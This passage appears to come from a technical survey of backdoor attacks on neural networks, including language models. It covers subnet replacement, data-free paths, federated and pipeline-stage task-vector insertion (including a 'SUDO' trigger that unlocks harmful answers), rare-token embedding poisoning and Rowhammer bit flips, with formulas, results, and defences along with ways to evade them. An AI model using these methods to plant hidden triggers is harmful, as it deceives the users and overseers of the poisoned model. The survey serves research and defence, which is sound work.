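S is the subnet's output, x is a clean image, T(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and a is a large number such as 20. The first term penalises any response to clean images, and the second penalises responses to triggered images that differ from a. If λ is 1, a is 20, and the subnet outputs 1 for a clean image and 17 for its triggered version, the loss is 1 + 9 = 10. A higher λ gives more weight to attack success relative to clean accuracy.

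The attacker then picks one neuron per hidden layer in the victim model and replaces the weights between them with the subnet's weights. It sets every weight between these neurons and the model's other neurons to zero, so that the subnet and the rest of the model don't interfere with each other. It then connects the subnet's last neuron to the target class with a weight of 1 and to all other classes with a weight of 0. The subnet now adds about 20 to the target class's score when an image contains the trigger and about 0 when it doesn't.

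The attacker needs to know the victim's architecture but none of its weights, and can train the subnet with a small set of unlabelled images. The same trained subnet therefore works on any model with a given architecture, such as the common image classifier VGG-16. Qi and colleagues were thinking of malware that overwrites part of a model on someone's computer, where a script can easily write to a file but can't easily run the model and analyse it.

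The edit reduces accuracy only slightly because large networks have more neurons than they need. The layers of VGG-16 have between 64 and 512 channels, and losing one of 512 makes little difference. The subnet takes up less than 0.05% of the model's capacity. Cutting its links to neighbouring channels affects more weights, but still only about 0.4% of those in a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels.

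Qi and colleagues defined ASR as the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, and the median was above 99% for every architecture they tried. Clean accuracy fell more in narrow networks, which have fewer neurons to spare. On CIFAR-10, the median loss was 0.24 percentage points for VGG-16, 3.45 for the much narrower ResNet-110 and 9.37 for MobileNet-V2, a compact model designed for phones. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the median loss ranged from 1.28 points for VGG-16 to 13.56 for MobileNet-V2. The loss also depends on which neurons the attacker overwrites. Federated learning typically runs on devices such as phones, so clients may be training the kinds of model that this edit damages most.

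### A path built without data

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced DFBA, an attack that removes the training step as well. It also uses one neuron per layer, but the attacker calculates the weights directly and needs no images.

The first neuron acts as a switch. The attacker sets its weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger area and keeps its existing weights inside that area. It then designs the trigger to excite the neuron as much as possible, giving each pixel its maximum value where the weight is positive and its minimum where the weight is negative. The bias is

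b = t − Σ w_n δ_n

where w_n are the weights inside the trigger area, δ_n are the trigger's pixel values and t is a small number, 0.1 by default. The neuron then outputs exactly t for any triggered image.

Suppose the trigger covers three pixels, with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 and pixel values between 0 and 1. The best trigger is (1, 1, 0), which gives a total of 0.6, so the bias is −0.5 and the output is 0.1. Only an image that almost matches the trigger can activate the switch. A clean image with pixel values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 in the same places gives 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, which ReLU turns into zero.

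Each later neuron on the path takes input only from the one before it and multiplies that input by a factor γ. In a four-layer network with γ = 10, the signal grows from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10. The last layer adds 100 to the target class's score and subtracts 100 from every other class's score.

Cao and colleagues report an ASR of 100% in ten combinations of dataset and model, with accuracy losses below three percentage points. Only one clean test image activated the path across all ten. They also prove that fine-tuning on clean data can't change the path if none of that data activates it. The proof relies on the same ReLU property as the guard bias. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, DFBA still had an ASR of 100%, compared with 88% for a handcrafted backdoor. The proof covers only the training signal, so weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would still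 gradually weaken the path.

The DFBA paper leaves testing in federated learning to future work. Its guarantee probably wouldn't hold if a client carried out the attack, because averaging would dilute the switch neuron's changed weights just as it dilutes a guard bias. With one attacker among ten participants, the averaged neuron would recover nine-tenths of its old weights outside the trigger area, and clean images would activate it again. DFBA would suit an attacker who can install the whole path at once.

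### The same edit from two positions

Sun, Li and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them chosen at random in each round. They divided the data in two ways. In the IID split, every client held a random sample of the images. In the non-IID split, each client held two blocks of 250 images, each from a single class, so no client had more than two of the ten classes.

The attacker trained a one-channel subnet on unlabeled images from Tiny-ImageNet, a public dataset, with either a white patch or a small logo as the trigger. A server with no access to clients' data could therefore do the same. The attack began once the model had roughly converged, at about round 50 for IID data and round 100 for non-IID data. Either a single malicious client replaced part of its copy of the model with this subnet in every round, or the server did so in the global model every ten rounds.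 These attacks were compared with a client that poisoned its data in every round and a server that edited the model only once, at the end.

The table gives the final ASR, followed by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Attack | White patch, IID | White patch, non-IID | Logo, IID | Logo, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client poisons its data every round | 100% / 1.75 | 0.02% / 5.98 | 12.34% / 1.47 | 13.27% / 5.94 |
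| Client replaces the subnet every round | 99.92% / 0.93 | 84.08% / 3.28 | 8.89% / 1.24 | 12.55% / 3.64 |
| Server replaces it once, at the end | 96.84% / 3.29 | 100% / 0.28 | 99.60% / 7.85 | 99.81% / 0.54 |
| Server replaces it every ten rounds | 100% / 0.42 | 100% / 0.17 | 99.76% / 0.26 | 99.86% / 0.23 |

The client's attack failed with the logo, where its ASR of 9% or 13% was about the level without a backdoor. It did much better with the white patch, but its ASR swung widely from round to round, so the final 99.92% depends on when training stopped and is weaker evidence than it looks. Sun, Li and colleagues describe the server's edit as consistently successful, and its ASR ended above 99% in all four settings.

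### What averaging does to a long chain

Sun, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to averaging. The dilution formula expresses this if s stands for the attacker's share of the weights that everyone receives next:

e(next) = s + (1 − s)(1 − r)e

As before, e is the fraction of the edit in the global model and r is the fraction that honest training removes per round. A client among ten participants has s = 0.1. A server that writes to the global model after averaging has s = 1, so the whole edit is present immediately and only honest training can weaken it.

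Dilution weakens a subnet especially severely because the trigger's signal must pass through every layer with weights, and VGG-16 has 16 of them. If every weight on the path has a fraction e of its intended value, the signal reaches the end with about e¹⁶ of its intended strength. This rough estimate ignores biases, the ordinary weights that averaging mixes in, and any layers that rescale the signal. With 90% of the edit in place, a signal intended to arrive at 20 arrives at about 3.7, and with 10% in place, almost nothing arrives.

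A client that takes part in every round can build up the edit, but it needs 22 rounds to reach 90% of the full edit even if honest training removes none of it. If honest training removes 1% of the edit per round, the edit settles at about 92% and the signal at about 5. If it removes 5%, the edit settles at 69% and the signal falls to 0.05. A small change in the removal rate can determine whether the backdoor works, which may be why the client's ASR was so unstable.

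The server's edit apparently lasted through the ten rounds between replacements, so either it eroded slowly or the final measurement came soon after a replacement. If clients' edits eroded slowly too, a persistent client should eventually have succeeded. Adding malicious clients should also have helped, but when Sun, Li and colleagues tried this with the logo on IID data, ASR did not rise and clean accuracy got much worse.

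One possible explanation is that a partial edit erodes faster. A complete subnet barely responds to clean images, so honest training changes it little. A diluted subnet still contains most of the old weights and takes part in ordinary classification, so honest clients keep adjusting it. If so, dilution both leaves the client's edit incomplete and speeds up its erosion.

The client's attack may also have failed because its edits changed different neurons each time. Sun, Li and colleagues say they chose the neurons at random, but not whether a client kept the same ones from round to round or whether several malicious clients used the same ones. If each edit used a new path, no path would receive more than a small fraction of the subnet, and the edits would damage more of the ordinary neurons. That would fit the result for extra attackers. Without a test in which every attacker edits the same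 path, we can't tell how much of the client's failure was inevitable.

### What repetition adds for a server

When the server edits the model after the last round, nobody averages the edit or trains over it. This makes it an ordinary post-training edit rather than an attack on training, even though the attacker also ran the training. Edits of this kind had already given an attack success rate (ASR) between 97% and 100%.

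Repeating the edit removes most of the accuracy loss. On IID data, the loss fell from 3.29 points to 0.42 with the white patch and from 7.85 to 0.26 with the logo, probably because honest clients repair the damage. The first replacement takes one channel per layer from the network and cuts some connections, and the clients' training then teaches the remaining channels to compensate. When the server writes the same subnet into the same place ten rounds later, it does less damage, so the clients' training helps to hide the backdoor.

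The benefit is less clear on non-IID data, where a single edit caused a loss of only 0.28 or 0.54 points. The large IID losses may also be partly due to an unlucky choice of neurons, since Qi and colleagues found a median loss of only 0.24 points for the same architecture and dataset. Sun, Li and colleagues give one result per setting, so chance is hard to rule out.

The experiments cover one architecture and one dataset, and the server always used plain averaging. No one has therefore shown that a client's subnet could get past robust aggregation, and the subnet worked poorly even under plain averaging. Robust aggregation can't protect against subnet replacement by the server, because the attacker runs the aggregation. Clients would have to check the model themselves. A freshly edited model contains conspicuous runs of zeros where the attacker cut the subnet's connections, and Cao and colleagues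 suggest counting zero weights as a defence against their own attack, DFBA. They also found that an attacker can evade this check by replacing the zeros with small random values, which left DFBA's ASR at 100% and lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

Sun, Li and colleagues also did not test how long the backdoor lasts if clients keep training the model after the server's final edit, for example to adapt it to their own data.

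### Owning one stage of a pipeline

An attacker can avoid dilution without running the server. In pipeline-parallel training, each participant's machine holds one stage of the model, a block of consecutive layers, and passes its output to the machine that holds the next stage. If only one machine holds a given stage, nobody averages its weights with another machine's.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one of the middle stages of a language model during fine-tuning. The attacker sees only the numbers that pass between stages, not the prompts or the generated text, so they can't poison the data. They try to make the model answer dangerous requests whenever the prompt contains the word SUDO.

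The backdoor is part training and part editing. Before the joint run begins, the attacker takes the public base model, freezes every stage except the one it will hold, and trains that stage on harmful answers to prompts with the trigger and safe answers to prompts without it. It then subtracts the original weights from the trained ones. The result is a list of changes, called a task vector, that produces the backdoor when added to the stage. During the joint run, the attacker does no backdoor training. It simply adds a tenth of the task vector to its own weights every 25 steps:

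θ(stage) ← θ(stage) + 0.1 · (θ(backdoored) − θ(base))

The attacker finishes inserting the vector at step 250, after ten additions. Here the attacker, not the server, decides how much of the edit to add at a time, and does so gradually to avoid disturbing the fine-tuning.

The test fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, split into four stages of four layers each, for 750 steps on finance conversations. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of dangerous prompts for which a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answer unsafe, reached 94% with the trigger. The same fine-tuning without an attack also made the model less safe, with an ASR of about 20%, so the backdoor accounts for the difference. Validation loss on the finance task was almost the same with and without the attack.

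The backdoor also survived further training. After the last addition, the model went through 500 more steps of fine-tuning, and then Ersoy and colleagues trained the finished model for another 500 steps to refuse dangerous requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of prompts. The safety training used a tenth of the earlier learning rate, so stronger training might have removed more of the backdoor.

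When the attacker added the whole vector at the start instead, safety training erased the backdoor. The abrupt change also caused a large spike in validation loss, according to *Backdoor in the Middle*, a blog post by Gensyn, the lead authors' employer. Ersoy and colleagues conclude that gradual insertion is more robust. They may be right, but the early edit was also followed by 750 steps of fine-tuning, and the gradual one by only 500 after it was complete. Adding the whole vector at step 250 would separate the effect of pace from that of timing.

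The attacker has to know the base model and which layers the attacker will hold. The base model is usually public in such projects, and an attacker who doesn't know which stage they will hold could prepare a vector for each one. Ersoy and colleagues tested one small model, always attacked the second stage, and left defences to future work.

The attacker may also not be the only one training its stage. Large decentralised runs often combine pipeline parallelism with data parallelism, so several machines train copies of the same stage on different data. *SENTINEL* (2026), which proposes a way to detect malicious machines in such systems and includes a run over 128 machines in different places, assumes that fewer than half of the workers at any stage are malicious. If five workers average their copies of a stage, the share s is back to 0.2, and an addition of 0.1 becomes 0.02. The attacker could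 add five times as much, but its copy would then stand out from the other four.

### A malicious server that trains instead of editing

A server in federated question answering has the same freedom as in DABS, but its goal is harder to achieve. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack in which the server makes a medical chatbot recommend a particular clinic when a user asks for one. The answer also has to make sense and read naturally, so raising the score of one class is not enough.

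The server waits until the last round because later honest updates would probably weaken a backdoor planted earlier. It then fine-tunes the averaged model on poisoned examples and releases it. Like the one-off edit in DABS, this avoids both dilution and erosion.

The difficulty lies in the data used for fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues compared three sources of examples in a trial with four clients and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of answers to triggered questions that contained the planted recommendation. A second language model rated the quality of answers out of ten, and the Llama model scored 7.69 before the attack.

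| Source of the server's examples | ASR | Quality on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

Only the clients' own data gave both a working backdoor and good answers. The server isn't supposed to have that data, so it reconstructs something similar. It infers from the clients' updates which words their training examples probably contained, then asks a language model to write questions and answers around those words, some with the trigger and the advertisement added. With these examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 88% and 100% for the Llama model across four datasets, and answers to ordinary questions stayed nearly as good as before. Reconstructing data from 5% of the updates was often enough. Results for Qwen3-8B were less consistent, with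 an ASR as low as 75% in some settings.

In DABS, by contrast, a subnet trained on unrelated photographs worked well. An image classifier's backdoor only has to detect a patch and raise one score, which has little to do with what the clients' images show, whereas a chatbot's backdoor has to produce a whole answer that fits the question.

Secure aggregation did not prevent the attack, because the combined update still revealed enough about the data. It also does not stop a server from changing the model afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that letting clients verify the aggregation could help with that, though the protocols would add a lot of overhead for models of this size.

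They mention parameter editing as one way to plant a backdoor in a language model, but their own attack uses fine-tuning. Editing could save the server from having to reconstruct data, if it could produce answers of the same quality. Subnet replacement in its present form is poorly suited to this, because the subnet connects to a single output and a recommendation takes many words.

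## Edited word embeddings in federated language models

Averaging hurt the client's subnet so badly because its signal had to pass through edited weights in every layer. In a language model, an attacker can confine the edit to the first step by changing only the embedding of one rare word, the numbers that represent it. Researchers first did this to finished models. Yoo and Kwak then had a federated client make the same kind of edit in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), and found that one malicious client in 100 was enough to plant the backdoor.

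### One row per token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings form a table with one row per token. In the base version of BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, the table has about 30,000 rows of 768 numbers each. The model uses only the rows for tokens in its input, so changing the row for the token "cf" has no effect on a sentence without "cf".

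The same is true during training. If "cf" doesn't occur in a batch of text, the training signal for its row is zero.

### Two edits to finished models

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, considered an attacker who publishes a language model that other people download and fine-tune. Their triggers were five rare tokens: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". They overwrote the rows of these tokens by a method they call embedding surgery, which has three steps:

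1. Fit a simple classifier to labelled text and pick ten words that strongly indicate the target class, such as "great" or "amazing" for positive reviews.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on clean labelled text and average the ten words' rows in that copy.
3. Write this average over each trigger's row in the model to be published.

The attacker therefore needs labelled text, either from the victim's own task or from a similar one.

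Embedding surgery alone makes a weak backdoor and is mainly useful as a starting point for a trained attack. Kurita and colleagues measured the label flip rate, the share of test texts from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class when they contain triggers. In one test on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, they fine-tuned the model at a fairly high learning rate. Surgery alone gave a flip rate of 30–39%, against 6% for a clean model. The full attack follows surgery with poisoned training of all the weights, plus a penalty on changes that conflict with later fine-tuning, and it reached 50–63%. The same training without surgery reached 10–51%.

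Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, showed that changing a single embedding row is enough to plant a backdoor if the attacker optimises that row. They started from a BERT classifier already trained on its task, inserted the trigger at random places in ordinary texts, and labelled all of these texts with the target class. They then used gradient descent to adjust only the trigger's row, rescaling it to its original norm after each step so that its size wouldn't reveal the change.

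This edit needs no task data. Yang and colleagues reasoned that an embedding row that forces the target class in almost any sequence of words will also do so in film reviews, so they trained it on Wikipedia sentences. They defined attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered test texts from other classes that the model assigned to the target class. With Wikipedia text alone, ASR was 100% on SST-2, 98.6% on longer film reviews from IMDb and 99.9% on Amazon reviews. Clean accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 92.55%. When they poisoned the whole model with the same Wikipedia text, clean accuracy fell to 62%.

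Long texts are harder to attack. An embedding row that Yang and colleagues trained on SST-2's short sentences worked on only 73% of Amazon reviews. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that a single trigger has less effect in a long text and that repeating it about every ten words restores the effect.

After three passes of fine-tuning on clean reviews, the backdoor's ASR was still between 98% and 100%, whether the attacker had used the victim's dataset or a different one. This suggested that the edited row might also survive federated learning, where honest participants fine-tune the model in much the same way in every round.

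### The same edit from a federated client

In Yoo and Kwak's attack, the malicious client first trains its copy of the global model normally on its own data. It then inserts the triggers into its own texts, labels those texts with the target class, and trains for up to 400 more steps in which only the triggers' embeddings change. It submits the result without scaling it up. Because the normal training comes first, the rest of the update looks like any other client's.

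Averaging creates a new difficulty. The client fits the row to its own copy of the model, but the row has to work in the global model, whose other weights will be different. Yoo and Kwak's answer is gradient ensembling. The client keeps global models that it received in earlier rounds, calculates how the row should change under each of them, and combines the answers. With three models the combined gradient is:

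ḡ = λ · g₀ + λ(1 − λ) · g₁ + (1 − λ)² · g₂

Here g₀ is the gradient under the current model, g₁ and g₂ are the gradients under progressively older ones, and λ sets how much the newest model counts. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the three gradients for one number in the row are 1, 0.6 and −0.8. The combined gradient is 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.45. The client still moves the number in the direction that suits the current model, but less than half as far, because the oldest model disagrees. The row that results should suit a range of models, including ones the client hasn't seen. (The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from this equation. It uses one past global model and two versions of the client's own.)

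The main tests used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with 100 clients and ten per round. The two tasks were SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, which sorts posts into 20 topics. The attackers' share was 0.5% for SST-2 and 1% for 20 Newsgroups. ASR, which Yoo and Kwak call backdoor accuracy, was the share of triggered test texts that the global model assigned to the target class at the end of training. In the table, a lower α means the clients' data are less alike, or more strongly non-IID.

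| Task | α | ASR, row edit alone | ASR with gradient ensembling | Standard error with ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1 | 91.3% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5 | 89.6% | 92.4% | 3.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 10 | 77.2% | 86.9% | 4.3 |
| SST-2 | 5 | 92.8% | 98.2% | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 98.2% | 99.1% | 0.4 |

Ensembling helped in every setting, although the gain of 2.8 points on 20 Newsgroups could easily be chance. The edit mostly worked even without ensembling. Clean accuracy was virtually the same as in runs with no attack. Poisoning the entire embedding table instead of a few rows lowered clean accuracy and weakened the backdoor, probably because averaging disturbed all the other rows the backdoor depended on.

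The attack can also make a model write whole sentences, which a subnet wired to one output can't do. Yoo and Kwak trained BART, a model that generates text, to write headlines for news stories, and edited three trigger rows to make it produce a specific fake headline. When 5% of clients were malicious, 85% of triggered stories got exactly that headline. When 3% were malicious, 63% did.

### What 0.1% of clients means

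Yoo and Kwak report an ASR above 90% on SST-2 with only 0.1% of clients malicious. Because 0.1% of their 100 clients would be a tenth of a client, they simulated this share by setting how often an attacker takes part. If a fraction ε of all clients is malicious and the server picks m per round, an attacker appears about once every 1/(εm) rounds. For ε = 0.1% and m = 10, that is once in 100 rounds. They trained for 200 rounds, so the backdoor came from about two attacks.

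Surprisingly, two attacks were enough. Under plain averaging with ten participants, one attack leaves 10% of the edit in the global model, and two leave at most 19%. A network may respond strongly to 19% of an edit, but the way the server combined updates is a likelier explanation.

In the classification tests, the server used momentum of 0.9 rather than plain FedAvg. In each round, it repeats 90% of its previous step and adds the new average. In the usual form of momentum, a single malicious update contributes 10% of the edit in the first round, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third, and so on, until the whole edit is in place. About 65% is in place after ten rounds and 90% after 22. Later honest updates would correct this drift for most weights, but almost none of them change a rare word's row.

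If this is right, momentum of 0.9 happened to cancel the dilution from ten participants, and the 0.1% result may not hold for a server that uses plain averaging. The attack on the headline task, which used plain FedAvg, needed 3–5% of clients to be malicious. That is consistent with this explanation, but writing a headline is also harder than choosing between two classes. Repeating the SST-2 test without momentum would show whether the explanation is right.

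### Why the row erodes so slowly

Yoo and Kwak argue that honest clients return a rare word's row almost unchanged, so averaging only scales the edit down. In terms of the background model, r is close to zero. After k attacking rounds under plain averaging, the fraction of the edit in the global model is then:

e = 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

An attacker who takes part in every round can therefore get arbitrarily close to 100%, and e does not change after the attacker stops.

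In practice, a few honest clients will have the word in their data. If one in 100 does, and training removes half of the edit from that client's copy, r averages 0.005 over all honest clients. The edit then settles at about 96% if the attacker takes part in every round, and halves in about 138 rounds after the attacker leaves.

A test in *Dim-Krum* (Zhang, Su and Sun, 2022) agrees with the formula. One malicious client among ten edited a trigger's embedding row in every round for 30 rounds. The test used a small convolutional text classifier and plain averaging. The formula predicts that 96% of the edit would be in place by the end, and the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99.4% over four datasets.

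However, an intact row can still stop working, because the attacker optimised it for the other weights as they were at the time, and honest clients keep changing those weights. Yoo and Kwak observed that the global model partly forgot the backdoor between attacks, and that ensembling reduced the forgetting. The main threat to this kind of edit is therefore drift in the rest of the network. It is unclear how quickly the backdoor would fade after the attacker left for good, because the attackers in these experiments kept returning. The closest test of durability is the 0.1% run, in which attacks were about 100 rounds apart.

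### What would let honest training reach the row

Four common features of language models could break the assumption that r is near zero.

Weight decay shrinks even the rows of absent words, though usually not by much. With Yoo and Kwak's learning rate of 0.00005 and a typical decay of 0.01, a thousand steps would shrink a row by 0.05%. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the same number of steps would shrink it by almost 10%. Kurita and colleagues found that mild weight decay left their flip rate at 100%, whereas raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut it to 65%. But their attack changed the whole model, so much of that drop may have come from changes outside the trigger rows.

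Tied embeddings are a more serious obstacle. Many models that generate text use the same table twice, once to read tokens and once to score every token as a possible next word. The second use gives every token in the vocabulary a training signal at every position in the text. For a token that isn't the right answer, the signal is p · h, where p is the probability the model gave it and h is the model's internal state at that point. For a rare word p is tiny but not zero, and Adam, the most common training algorithm, rescales each weight's signal by its recent size, so even a tiny signal can move a row a long way if it keeps pointing in the same direction. Tying also removes the guarantee about clean text, since an edited row can change how often the model writes the trigger word. But tying doesn't necessarily stop the attack, since the fake headline attack still worked on BART, which ties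 its tables in its standard form.

The tokeniser also limits the choice of trigger, which has to be a single token that honest clients rarely use. An invented word won't work, because the tokeniser would split it into common pieces. Honest clients constantly train the embeddings of those pieces, and editing them would damage the model's performance on ordinary text. This is why the triggers are odd fragments such as "cf", and why Yoo and Kwak had to pick new ones ("RH", "UI" and "GF") for BART, which uses a different tokeniser.

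The fourth feature is a frozen embedding table. If clients train and return only other weights, a malicious client cannot submit an edited row. But if a supplier edited the row before federated training began, freezing protects the edit, because r is exactly zero.

### Which defences stopped it

The defences that Yoo and Kwak describe as needing little computation did little to stop the attack. Checking each submitted model's accuracy can't reveal an edit that doesn't affect clean accuracy. Norm clipping, set as tightly as possible without harming the main task, disturbed the backdoor during training but left its final ASR almost unchanged. The edit adds little to the update's norm because it affects so few weights. For example, if honest training changes a model by a norm of 0.4 and the edit changes a separate row by 0.3, the total is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, which was the clipping limit in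 these tests. Ordinary data poisoning also worked fairly well without clipping, but clipping removed much of its effect. Adding enough random noise to the updates to hurt the main task still left ASR at about 75%.

The coordinate-wise median should be ideal against this edit, because if nine clients return a row unchanged and one returns it edited, the median change is zero. Yoo and Kwak found that it stopped the attack until about 20% of clients were malicious, though aggregation made training take four to five times as long. Multi-Krum worked when fewer than 10% were malicious, but it lowered clean accuracy by about seven points.

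Zhang and colleagues got quite different results with one attacker among ten clients. ASR was still 80.7% under the median. Krum cut it to 11.5% and lost only about one point of accuracy, while CRFL, which combines a norm limit with noise, cut it to 46.3%. The median result is hard to reconcile with the idea that honest clients don't change the row, since nine unchanged rows would have blocked the edit. Perhaps the trigger words weren't rare enough in these datasets, so honest clients' values varied and the median could shift slightly towards the attacker in each round. Until someone explains the difference, relying on the median alone would be unwise.

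A federated server could also run a simple check on the finished global model, even under secure aggregation. Kurita and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both suggest inserting each rare word in the vocabulary into a set of clean sentences and looking for words that push nearly all of them into one class. Kurita and colleagues' triggers stood out clearly in sentiment and toxicity classifiers, but less so in a spam filter where the attack had been weaker. They expect triggers made of several words to evade the check.

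### Adapter-based tuning

These results are for the language models of 2022, when clients typically trained every weight of a fairly small model. Federated tuning of large models now mostly uses LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA as the mainstream method and notes that clients and server exchange only the adapter's weights. Zhu and colleagues used the same arrangement in their adapter tests. The embedding table is usually frozen, so a client can't carry out Yoo and Kwak's attack. An operator who adds new tokens to the vocabulary normally has to train those tokens' embedding rows, which could make the attack possible again.

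No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to test an embedding-row edit under adapter-based federated tuning. A 2025 survey, *Federated Large Language Models*, still cites the 2021 and 2022 work for attacks on embeddings. *FedGraph* (2026) calls backdoors in federated fine-tuning underexplored, and its own experiments adapt data poisoning.

Rare words still make good triggers. Zhao and colleagues used tokens such as "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq" in poisoned training data for adapter-tuned language models. They assumed that all 25 clients were honest but had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from their users, and that these examples made up 10% of each client's data. ASR was the share of triggered questions for which the model's output exactly matched the attacker's intended output, including an invitation to click a malicious link. With no defence, it was between 78% and 99% across four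 question-answering datasets. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean barely lowered it in most cases, because every client's update carried the backdoor and none stood out.

In those experiments the backdoor is in the adapter, whose matrices process every token. It therefore lacks both advantages of an edited embedding row, because honest clients train the same matrices on all their text and inputs without the trigger may also be affected.

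## Bit flips in a client's memory during training

The attackers described so far could write to the weights through their role as the model's supplier, a client or the server. Someone who only runs a program on the same computer can also change weights, by disturbing the memory chips that hold them. Researchers first used this method to plant backdoors in finished models, and then in models that one party was fine-tuning. *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips* (Vuillod, Hector and colleagues, 2026) extended it to federated learning. The paper reports that simulated faults in one client's memory, at most ten per round, were enough to plant a backdoor, and that in one type of model the backdoor still worked after more than 1,000 rounds.

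A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. A program that accesses one row of cells very rapidly can drain charge from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The Rowhammer attack does this deliberately, which lets a program with no special permissions change another program's data.

### Choosing a trigger and a few bits together

In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) planted the first backdoor of this kind in a model already in use. A Rowhammer attacker can change only a few bits, far too few to write a whole subnet into the model. TBT therefore adapts the trigger to the model to change the weights as little as possible.

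The attacker first finds which neurons feeding the last layer matter most to the target class. They then adjust the pixels of a small patch, the trigger, until it makes those neurons respond strongly. Next, they train their own copy of the model, changing only the last-layer weights attached to those neurons, so that triggered images go to the target class and clean images keep their labels. Finally, they compare the old and new weights in binary to find which bits to flip in the victim's memory.

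TBT attacks models with 8-bit weights, which store each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes a weight by 128, for example from 5 to −123. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, flipping 84 of the 88 million bits made the model assign 92% of triggered test images to the target class, a share called the attack success rate (ASR).

*ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of flips to 12 for the same network and dataset, with an ASR of 94%. TBT changes a fixed number of weights in the last layer, whether or not each change is worth the bit flips it requires. ProFlip can choose weights from any layer and picks them one at a time. At each step it looks for the weight where a large change would help the backdoor most and finds the best new value for it, repeating this until the ASR is high enough. Chen and colleagues report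 up to 34 times fewer flips than TBT, because they count 413 flips for TBT on this task. TBT's own figure is 84, which makes the reduction sevenfold.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng et al., 2025) showed that flipping a single bit can be enough to plant a backdoor in a finished model with full-precision weights.

TBT and ProFlip both require the attacker to know every weight exactly. Their backdoors also disappear when the victim reloads the model from disk, because the flips change only the copy in memory.

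### What one flip does to a 32-bit weight

Models in training usually store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The first bit gives the sign, the next eight form the exponent, and the last 23 form the mantissa, which supplies the digits. The value is:

w = ± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

where the mantissa is a fraction between 0 and 1. The number 0.064, for example, is 2⁻⁴ × 1.024, so its exponent is 123, or 01111011 in binary.

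Flipping a weight's sign bit reverses its sign, and flipping a mantissa bit changes its size by at most half. Changing the lowest exponent bit from 0 to 1 doubles the weight, and the same change to the second, third or fourth-lowest exponent bit multiplies it by 4, 16 or 256. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 would multiply the weight by 2¹²⁸, which would wreck the model.

During training, the attacker can't see the weights and has to decide in advance which bits to flip. A flip from 0 to 1 does nothing if training has already changed the bit to 1. Mantissa bits change constantly, so they make poor targets. Exponent bits are much more stable as long as the weight stays near its starting value. If a weight starts at 0.064, for example, its third-lowest exponent bit remains 0 while the weight is between about 0.008 and 0.125.

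Fine-tuning usually meets this condition. It starts from a pretrained model, which anyone can download, and changes each weight only slightly. An attacker would have no such reference point for a model trained from random weights.

### Flipping bits while one party fine-tunes

In *DeepVenom* (2024), Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues made the flips permanent by causing them during fine-tuning. The program continues training from the altered weights and saves the result.

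The victim downloads a pretrained image classifier, replaces its last layer and fine-tunes all the weights. The attacker runs a program on the same machine, knows which pretrained model the victim started from, and has about 5% of the victim's data. Because the attacker can't see the victim's weights, they fine-tune five copies of the pretrained model themselves. They then look for one trigger and one set of bits to flip that work in all five copies, hoping these will also work in the victim's model.

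Across five combinations of network and dataset, the victim's model assigned an average of 97.8% of triggered images to the target class after 11 to 49 bit flips. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. The flips were not responsible for the whole effect, because the trigger alone fooled the unaltered model on 47–59% of images in three of the five tests, and on 18% and 1.5% in the other two.

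Further training weakened the backdoor after the first batch of flips, so the attacker kept testing the rehearsal models and prepared another batch whenever their ASR dropped below 97%. Later batches often needed only one or two flips, and the backdoor became more stable with each batch.

Cai and colleagues carried out the whole attack on real computers with two generations of standard memory, DDR3 and DDR4, and more than 99% of attempted flips succeeded. The victim was training on a CPU. They simulated the flips in software for graphics processors, where most training takes place.

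DeepVenom's attacker has to know the victim's task. *WBP* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement. Its attacker has only the pretrained model and 256 images from ImageNet, the dataset the model was pretrained on. The attacker doesn't know what classes the victim's model will have, so can't target a particular one.

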